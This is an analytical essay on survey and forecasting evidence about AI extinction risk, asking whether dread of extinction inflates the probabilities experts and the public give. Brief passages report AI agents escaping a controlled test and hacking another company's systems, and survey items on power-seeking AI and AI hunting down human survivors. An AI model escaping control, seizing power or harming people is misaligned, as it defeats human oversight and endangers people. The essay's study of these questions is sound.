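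Her first argument is about rounding. If someone's real guess is 0.0001% and they feel they have to enter a whole number, they should enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She adds that many researchers give much higher answers. If 5% really means under 1%, it isn't clear what 10% or 50% would mean.

This would be convincing if people began with a tiny number and then rounded it, but the public sample's median in percentages was also 5%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. Some people may begin with a feeling rather than a number. They may feel that extinction is unlikely but worth taking seriously, and look for the point on the scale that matches, which could well be 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

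Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, the effect had turned up only once. If thinking about rare events reliably lowered people's numbers, she would expect researchers who had thought more about the subject to give lower answers, since they would have met such comparisons by now. They give similar or somewhat higher answers. This argument has a gap, because researchers who find the risk plausible are more likely to keep thinking about it. Still, the researchers' 5% isn't just a first reaction that disappears with reflection. The median was also 5% among researchers who had given the matter little or no thought, so it doesn't depend on people with a special interest in AI risk.

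A 600,000-fold exaggeration among AI researchers seems unlikely, though nobody has asked them to answer on an odds scale that includes examples of rare events. A threefold or tenfold exaggeration is quite possible and would matter a good deal.

### Three wordings for the AI researchers

AI Impacts did vary the wording of its extinction question, and it assigned the versions at random. In 2022, only some of the researchers received the question, which had two versions. In 2023, nearly all of the researchers received it, and there were three versions. All the versions covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and they differed only in the cause and the time limit.

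| Version of the question | 2022: answers, mean, median | 2023: answers, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 149; 15.7%; 5% | 1,321; 16.2%; 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 162; 20.5%; 10% | 661; 19.4%; 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 655; 14.4%; 5% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Someone could also use a perfectly obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone. The second version therefore describes a narrower event than the first, so nobody should think it more probable. Yet respondents gave it higher probabilities in both years.

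No researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one version. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the 4.8-point gap between the averages in 2022. With only 149 and 162 answers, the gap is about 1.75 times its standard error.

Rounding exaggerates the gap between the medians. Researchers mostly choose numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small change in their answers can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 51.4% of those who saw the control version gave 10% or more. If two people in a hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

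In 2023 the gap between the averages narrowed to 3.2 points, but the samples were much larger, and based on the published figures, the gap was about 2.7 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, so the control wording probably does raise answers a little.

Both versions describe the outcome in exactly the same words, so severity doesn't explain the difference in answers. The version about control names a mechanism, which can make an event easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did in the Cold War experiment that Yudkowsky describes. Awkward wording could also explain the difference. The question asks about human inability to control AI "causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could take it to mean "If humans can't control these systems, how likely is extinction?" The answer to that question should be higher.

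Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question can't make the event more likely, and the average estimate fell as expected, from 16.2% to 14.4%. The median stayed at 5%. Either researchers think most of the danger falls within that period, or some of them didn't pay much attention to the limit.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic objection from critics, that framing the questions around extinction biases the survey. Random assignment can't settle this, because every version mentions extinction. That would take the clean test, which varies only the consequences of an AI failure.

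### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

Another question in the survey comes slightly closer to testing the effect of high stakes. Researchers assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

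The stakes are enormous at both ends of the answer scale. If high stakes alone made people overestimate probabilities, they should give too much probability to both ends and too little to the middle. Dread should raise only the probability they give the bad end.

In 2023, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. AI Impacts writes that high hopes and dire concerns usually occur together.

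But honest uncertainty would also produce this pattern. Someone who believes that AI will be extremely powerful, and has little idea how people will use it, should expect extreme results in one direction or the other. We can't tell whether the extremes are inflated without knowing how much weight they deserve, which is what's in dispute. The pattern does make dread alone a less natural explanation for the typical answer, because it's hard to see why fear of extinction would make a pessimist expect wonderful outcomes.

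Repeating the survey gives a slightly better test, and it shows no visible sign that alarming publicity raised the estimates. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, many well-known researchers signed open letters about AI risk and newspapers discussed extinction at length. If that publicity had frightened researchers into higher estimates, the probability they gave the extremely bad outcome should have risen. Its average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The average for the first extinction question hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. However, AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, which changed the mix of respondents somewhat, and a lot else happened in AI that year.

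One comparison within the 2023 survey points the other way. Everyone who completed the survey answered both the five-outcome question and one of the extinction questions. An extremely bad outcome includes extinction, and the five-outcome question assumes that the powerful AI gets built. So the extremely bad outcome should generally have received a higher probability than extinction caused by AI, unless researchers think that much weaker AI could also wipe people out. But its average was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

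People give 9% when the question mentions extinction only as an example and 16% when it puts extinction in the main clause. That difference could be read as a severity effect, but the answer format changes too. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes can't give one a large share without taking it from the others, so they have to think about good and middling futures as well, which they don't have to do when they just enter a single percentage.

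Neither explanation fits the 2022 averages, which were 14% and 15.7% for the same two questions, with the same difference in form. If horror at the word "extinction" or the need to add up to 100% explained the 2023 gap, a similar gap should have appeared in 2022. The medians were 5% for both questions in both years, so the change is among the researchers who gave high answers. A closer look at individual responses might explain the change, but until someone does that, the gap is poor evidence of a severity effect.

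In the same survey, between 649 and 667 researchers also rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. AI Impacts calls it arguably the most sinister on the list, since it is central to arguments that AI could cause extinction. By contrast, 82% thought it likely or very likely that AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. These answers show that researchers don't simply give the highest ratings to whatever would be worst. They don't rule out a severity effect, because researchers may still have rated the power-seeking trait higher than it deserved.

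### Large effects of wording where nothing is frightening

The survey's questions about the timing of AI progress show that these researchers' answers can change a great deal depending on how a question is asked, even when the subject is harmless.

AI Impacts asked researchers about timing in two ways. Half were given fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone within each. The other half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. Both sets of answers describe a curve of probability over time, so they should lead to the same date. In 2023, researchers given fixed years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

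Forecasts differ even more between two milestones that sound nearly identical. High-level machine intelligence is when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labour is when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. If occupations consist of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time, but in 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

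AI Impacts doesn't know why. One possible reason is that researchers who were asked about occupations first answered questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and were asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away, much as thinking about lightning may make extinction seem rarer. Researchers may also have understood the two definitions differently, for example by thinking of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

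*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also counts framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. A strange or unstable answer about extinction needs no special explanation based on fear, because the same people give unstable answers about when machines will be able to drive trucks and perform surgery. An experiment on severity would have to find an effect beyond this general instability.

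### The fourth survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, announcing them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, invitations went to 19,874 addresses and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

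The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. As with the control wording, the answers shifted modestly, but the median doubled because it moves between round numbers. With the versions of the question combined, 51% of the 1,489 researchers who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The researchers disagree with each other far more than their answers change from one year to the next. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in a survey from the same month, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Every version of the question describes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, so severity could explain this spread only if it affected some researchers much more than others.

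The timing questions again gave different dates for tasks and for occupations, though the gap was smaller than before. Researchers now put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and on the automation of all occupations by 2098, a gap of 56 years. They also rated how concerning various scenarios would be over the next thirty years, and the most severe scenarios were not rated the most concerning. The spread of false information through AI, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. As AI Impacts pointed out in its paper on the 2023 survey, such ratings mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they can't show whether severity raises or lowers the probabilities people give. They do show that severity alone doesn't determine what these researchers say they worry about.

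### The pull of fixed boxes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also asked people to divide up a total. For each of 24 AI risks, 272 experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its results have attracted attention because they are so high. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they do now, the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities.

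A catastrophe here is a much milder event than the extinction to which AI researchers gave a 5% chance, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound by comparison. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defines severity levels for ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, and so does $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy. Experts were to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anybody.

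The choice of five answer levels may also have raised the estimates. An expert who has no idea puts 20 points on each level, and one with a weak opinion may start from that even split and adjust it too little. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophic harm is 2% but gives an answer halfway between this and the even split. They will put 11 points on the catastrophic level (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20), which is above the 10% line. If the form had used ten levels, dividing the milder harms more finely and leaving the catastrophic level unchanged, the even split would be 10 points each. The same person would then put 6 points on the catastrophic level (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10), which is below the line.

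Nobody knows whether the experts did this, but it is plausible because all 24 risks stayed above 5% for catastrophic harm, even on the assumption that organisations and governments take sensible and affordable precautions. According to the study, the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. Harms defined as the same level may also differ in severity, since a lasting authoritarian takeover could be far worse than a million deaths.

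Dread could also have raised the points people gave the catastrophic level. But a severity scale like this can't separate dread from the tendency to spread points evenly across the boxes, because the worst outcome always has its own box. The five-outcome question for AI researchers has the same weakness, although respondents in 2023 gave the worst outcome 9% on average, well below the 20% of an even split.

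Offering ranges of probability can shift answers in a similar way. Kestin and Soares had their Harvard audience choose from seven ranges, whereas the AI researchers had typed in a number, and they list this among the possible reasons the audience's answers were so much higher. The audience's enthusiasm for the subject was probably a bigger factor, but nobody can separate the two effects because everyone there saw the same ranges.

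A small change to a study like the Delphi one would separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of dread. Half of the experts would see the five levels and half would see the ten, with the same definition of catastrophic harm. Any difference in the points the two groups gave that level would come from the boxes. Making the same comparison with a harmless question, such as how many new AI models a company will release, would show how strongly the boxes affect answers when there is nothing to dread.

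## Public polls on AI and extinction

Most national polls on AI and extinction measure how worried people are, how high a priority they think prevention should be, or how likely they think extinction is, using answers such as "somewhat likely" rather than numerical probabilities. A person can give very different answers to these questions without contradiction. For example, a nervous flyer may worry about a crash, know that one is very unlikely, and still want the government to spend its safety budget on roads.

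### How worried people are

Since 2023 the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2023, 19% of the 20,810 adults it asked were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned.

Neither answer corresponds to a particular probability. By Price's rule, a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand has good reason to be very concerned, because extinction would kill everyone. Severity should therefore raise people's worry even when it doesn't affect the probability they give.

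A population can also have a larger share of concerned people than another and yet give a lower average probability. Suppose everyone in one town puts the chance of extinction at 2% and is concerned. In another town, ten people in a hundred are certain of extinction and concerned, while the other ninety put the chance at zero and aren't concerned. A poll would find 100% concerned in the first town and 10% in the second, but the average probability would be 2% in the first and 10% in the second.

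Americans seem to worry about very unlikely events. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, looked at which causes of extinction besides AI worried people in YouGov's polling. They included asteroids, infertility and alien invasion. The philosopher Toby Ord, who advises the charity, puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at about one in a million.

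Small changes of wording also matter. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is far above YouGov's 46%. Worry may well have grown in the three years between the polls, but Quinnipiac also asked about a much weaker claim. A threat may come to nothing, and "could potentially" covers almost any chance above zero. The 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, so counting only the very concerned would roughly halve the figure.

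### How likely people think it is

Some polls do ask about likelihood. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The poll also found that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet in the same poll, according to Android Central (2025), 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

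Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have called both of those outcomes likely, assuming everyone answered both questions. It is hard to see how both could be more probable than not. These people may have answered carelessly, or they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean something like 30%, in which case they didn't contradict themselves. Either way, the 53% doesn't show that half of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity.

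In a later poll, about half as many people called extinction likely. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The difference probably comes from the samples and the questions rather than from a change in opinion during the seven months between the polls, because most other measures suggest that Americans were becoming more negative about AI.

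Asking people which causes of extinction are most likely gives even weaker evidence of how probable they think extinction is, because someone who considers it a one-in-a-million possibility can still name the most likely cause. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

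The most widely reported poll of autumn 2026 asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, conducted it for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of the 2,064 American respondents said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to 72news.ru's Russian report, *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*.

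"Risk" usually covers both how likely something is and how bad it would be. A surgeon who warns of a significant risk of death may mean 3%, but few people would call a 3% chance of a bruise significant. Someone could therefore call the risk of extinction significant because extinction is so bad, while giving it a low probability. Severity would have raised their answer without raising the probability they give, so this wouldn't be a severity effect.

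The median answer in the Politico poll was "moderate". The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction when they answered in percentages. These could be the same opinion expressed in different ways, although the surveys are years apart and only one was limited to graduates. The 17% who chose "almost certainly" are harder to explain as people who think extinction is unlikely but care about the stakes. Some may mean it literally, and others may be expressing dislike of AI.

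### How a share becomes a probability

Politico summarised its poll by writing that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure leaves out people who saw a very small risk, even though they also think AI could do it. Including them raises the share to 78%. A reader can easily mistake 63% for the probability of extinction, when it is only the share of people who chose one of three answers.

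Other outlets reported the answers as emotions. Common Dreams changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described the poll as one about the odds of extinction, but then used it as a sign of how negatively people feel about AI.

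Reporting can turn worry into belief in the same way. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a September poll that most Americans "worry" AI models will act on their own to harm people. Salvanto's accompanying video is titled *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, which presents the worry as a prediction.

Some of this is probably unavoidable, because headlines are short and "63% call the risk at least moderate" is duller than "terrified". But some coverage was more careful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) kept to what people had said. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on all six countries in the Politico poll, stated explicitly that the figures are not a scientific estimate of the probability of extinction.

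### Are worse harms rated more likely?

If severity strongly inflated people's estimates, we might expect them to give the worst harms high ratings. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of an autumn 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that asked about several harms of different severity.

| Possible consequence of the growth of AI | Share who see a "high risk" |
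|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction is by far the worst harm on the list, but fewer people saw a high risk of it than of any other. This result is more telling because the question used the word "risk", and people may consider severity as well as probability when they call a risk high. If they did, extinction's severity would have pushed its rating up.

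Extinction also worries fewer people than milder harms do. YouGov found that 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. If people thought all three were equally likely, they should worry most about extinction. The simplest explanation is that they think it is much less likely, though it may also just feel remote.

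The polls count against the idea that severity dominates these judgments, but they can't rule out an effect of the size found in the orchard experiments. Misinformation and hacking already happen, so they should get higher ratings than an event that has never happened. If 20% of people would see a high risk of extinction judging only the evidence, and dread raised this to 33%, extinction would still come last.

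Some answers may reflect people's general attitude to AI rather than their estimates of likelihood. In the ABC poll, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction. Yet 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and it would be odd to find a tool helpful but doubt that it will make any task easier. A more natural reading is that many people who dislike AI rate any benefit low and any danger high. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society.

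Answers also differed by party. Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. The gap was larger for inequality, at 66% to 36%, so parties can also disagree about a risk that doesn't involve extinction.

Groups that see AI's harms as more severe may also see them as more likely. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cite a study in which American voters considered society-wide AI risks both more likely and more impactful than AI experts did. As with the experts' severity ratings, people's general view of AI could explain both opinions.

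### Did worry follow events?

YouGov's repeated question gives the longest trend.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), which surveyed 1,989 adults. The low point of 36% comes from MarketingProfs, with a sample of 1,110. The last two figures come from YouGov (2025). The June survey had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. If the March survey was similar, a difference of less than nearly six points between the two could easily be due to chance, so the rise from 37% to 43% is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

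Extinction was equally bad in every round, so its severity alone can't explain why worry fell and then rose. The AI agent incidents of 2026 can't explain the rise either, because it happened in 2025.

By 2026 the change depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same events, but they may have read different news about them or trusted different people to interpret them. President Trump, for example, has called warnings about AI a "hoax". The comparison doesn't show when liberals changed their minds, so some of the rise may have come before the incidents.

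In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

The clearest comparisons across these months show little change, although they cover views of AI in general, not extinction. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August, a difference that could easily be chance. By then 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so most people had heard at least some of the warnings.

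Answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life changed mainly before the incidents. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%.

Worry about AI also appears to be growing. In a YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Views were already worsening in March, so the incidents can't be the whole cause.

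The effects of events and coverage are difficult to separate, because nearly everyone learns about incidents from the news. The prominent warnings followed the hacking revelations within weeks, and Politico and Quinnipiac asked about human survival after both. A pollster could have learned more by asking the same extinction question in June, August and late September. A rise in concern by August would have suggested that the incidents and their coverage caused it, while a rise only in September would have suggested that the warnings did.

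Even a clear rise would not have shown that severity inflates people's probabilities, because an escaped agent and an insider's warning both frighten people and give them evidence.

### Likely, but not a priority

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 27% called extinction likely, and 25% called it likely but left AI out of their top two. So only about 2% of voters both called extinction likely and named AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who called extinction likely named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding makes these fractions uncertain, but calling extinction likely seems to have made little difference to whether people named AI.

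A voter may believe what they told the pollster and still name the cost of living, because they think politicians can do something about prices and nothing about AI. A question about two top issues therefore can't show that these voters "don't care", as the headline says, or that they don't believe their own answers.

It is also easier to agree that preventing extinction is a priority than to rank it above something else. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* surveyed Americans about this statement and cautions that people who agree with it may not support policies that would make AI a comparable priority. The survey sensibly asked about the likelihood of extinction separately, because people can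 support the statement at almost any probability.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful evidence on how the probability people give a risk relates to the priority they give it. Its five studies had 2,147 participants in the United States and China and covered extinction from any cause. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. Participants thought preventing it deserved far more resources, but said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention should be the highest priority.

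Respondents wanted far more spent on preventing extinction, but their typical estimate of its probability was 5%, a sixth of the level they said would justify making it the top priority. This suggests that people can separate how likely extinction is from how much it matters, at least when a survey asks about each. If they were giving a probability just to say that extinction matters a lot, their estimates should have been high.

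The 30% threshold also suggests that severity affects people's priorities less than one might expect. Suppose preventing extinction and solving a problem that is certain to occur have the same cost and chance of success. Someone who multiplies probability by badness and starts to prioritize extinction when its probability reaches 30% must think it is only about 3.3 times as bad as the other problem (1 ÷ 0.3). That is a very low ratio when comparing the death of everyone with most problems governments face. People probably don't make this calculation, and they may want a threat to be fairly likely before they prioritize it over problems that are already hurting someone.

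*The Psychology of Existential Risk* surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. They thought it should be prevented, but they didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. The finality of extinction may therefore add little to any dread people already feel about mass death.

But dread could have inflated the 5% even if respondents distinguished probability from priority. Someone whose evidence supports 1% might say 5% out of dread and still give 30% as the threshold for top priority. The two medians also don't show how many people gave a threshold above their own estimate. And the 5% comes from a percentage scale, which can produce much higher answers than "1 in X".

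The threshold also depends on what people consider first. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment with the city of one million, considering the smaller disaster first cut the median threshold by about half, although the researchers conclude that people's views on the relative importance of preventing extinction are hard to change with reasoning. People may have no settled threshold and work one out when surveyed, much as they seem to do with the probability.

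## What the forecasting tournament found

Participants in the XPT had months to think about extinction, rather than the few seconds a poll allows. They also wrote down their reasons and could win money for forecasting and arguing well. If dread mostly affects quick answers, it should have influenced their forecasts less than it influences poll responses.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, but sources differ on how many were in each group. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Institute's full report gives 80 experts, which is almost certainly right, because it lists 32 specialists in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, for a total of 80. The raw data also contain answers about AI extinction from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80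 given in the summary.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams drawn from their own group. Experts and superforecasters then worked together in mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. The tournament had 59 questions, many of which covered several dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the total at 172, apparently counting each date separately, and 38 of those now have known outcomes.

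Rewarding accurate forecasts about extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. The Institute could check short-run forecasts against events, but for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, past experiments have validated the method. Participants could also earn money for arguments that persuaded others.

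The XPT's payments for accuracy gave forecasters no direct reason to remove dread or complacency from their own estimates of extinction by 2100. Someone who put AI extinction at 30% would still score very well if they correctly guessed that the median expert would say 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Their own 30% would not reduce their payment, and neither would an estimate of one in a billion.

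To count as a catastrophe in the tournament, an event today would have to kill over 800 million people within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. An event could count as extinction even if a few isolated communities survived.

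### The medians

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6.0 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The AI and nuclear rows show estimates from specialists in each risk, while the rows for any cause cover all the experts in the project. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, explains this in an interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). We therefore can't subtract 3% from 6% and conclude that experts see a 3% chance of extinction from everything except AI. Later in the interview, Karger mistakenly recalls the estimates for all causes together, 6% and 1%, as the estimates for AI.

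Ratios of medians are rough. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement notes that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times the lower end for experts. If the errors are independent and symmetrical in relative terms, the true value of the 6.0 ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. The nuclear ratio is even less certain, because only a dozen nuclear experts took part. One unofficial recount of the raw data puts their median at 3%, which would make the ratio about 40.

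People within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. As with the AI researchers' answers, severity could explain this spread only if it affected some people far more than others.

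Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so both groups' estimates could be too high or too low. The public's answers fell sharply when the Institute asked for odds instead of percentages, but it has not run the same comparison on the tournament's participants. Superforecasters were at least willing to give very low percentages, and their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million.

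### Does AI stand out?

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Their estimates of extinction risk differed by 2.6 points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear weapons. But the ratios between their estimates were nearly the same, at 7.9 for AI and 7.4 for nuclear weapons.

The gap in points is five times larger for AI than for the other cause, but the ratios match. A severity effect would produce this pattern if it multiplied experts' estimates, but not if it added a fixed number of points, which would make the gap about the same for both causes. Measured as a ratio, the disagreement about AI therefore gives no reason to reject the severity account.

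The matching ratios would also appear if experts were more pessimistic about everything, for reasons unrelated to dread. Experts think AI is 5.5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and superforecasters think it is 5.1 times as likely, so the two groups nearly agree on how the risks compare. Dread of extinction can't explain why both groups rank AI higher, because the outcome is the same in both cases.

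Superforecasters' estimates also depend heavily on how each disaster would work. They put nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI catastrophe, yet they thought AI was more likely to cause human extinction. Their medians imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because an AI could hunt down survivors, while people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive at least the first nuclear explosions.

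Superforecasters still cared about AI risk despite giving it a low probability. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had $50 billion to allocate from scratch, in the survey after the tournament. They seem to have followed something like Price's rule, letting the stakes affect their priorities while keeping their probabilities low.

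### From catastrophe to extinction

Experts and superforecasters disagree more when the outcome is worse. Experts' estimates of the risk from all causes combined are 2.2 times superforecasters' for catastrophe and 6 times for extinction. For AI alone, the ratio rises from 5.6 to 7.9. We would expect this pattern if severity inflated experts' estimates more than superforecasters'.

The change for AI is small, however. Judging by the medians, experts think 25% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction (3 ÷ 12), and superforecasters think 18% would (0.38 ÷ 2.13). The experts' share is 1.4 times the superforecasters', while their probability of an AI catastrophe is 5.6 times as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives the gap on extinction, which is about 7.9 times. So most of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

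If experts' extra horror at extinction explained the whole difference between 25% and 18%, their estimate without it would be 18% of 12%, or about 2.1%. That horror would then account for less than one percentage point of their 3%, and the lower estimate would still be more than five times the superforecasters'. The total effect of severity could be larger, because dread of 800 million deaths could also have inflated the 12%.

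Disagreement about whether an AI catastrophe would be total can explain the difference between 25% and 18% without involving dread. Several teams argued that reducing humanity to 5,000 people would be extremely hard. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples may number about ten thousand. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote tribes than raccoons, since neither would threaten it. Someone who expects an AI to want every resource, or to be very thorough, will find these arguments less reassuring.

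Astral Codex Ten lists several ways an AI could kill a large part of humanity without killing everyone. It might help terrorists build a biological weapon with no plan of its own, lose a war against humans, or win one and leave the survivors alone. A forecaster who finds these scenarios plausible should give a low probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, however frightening they find extinction.

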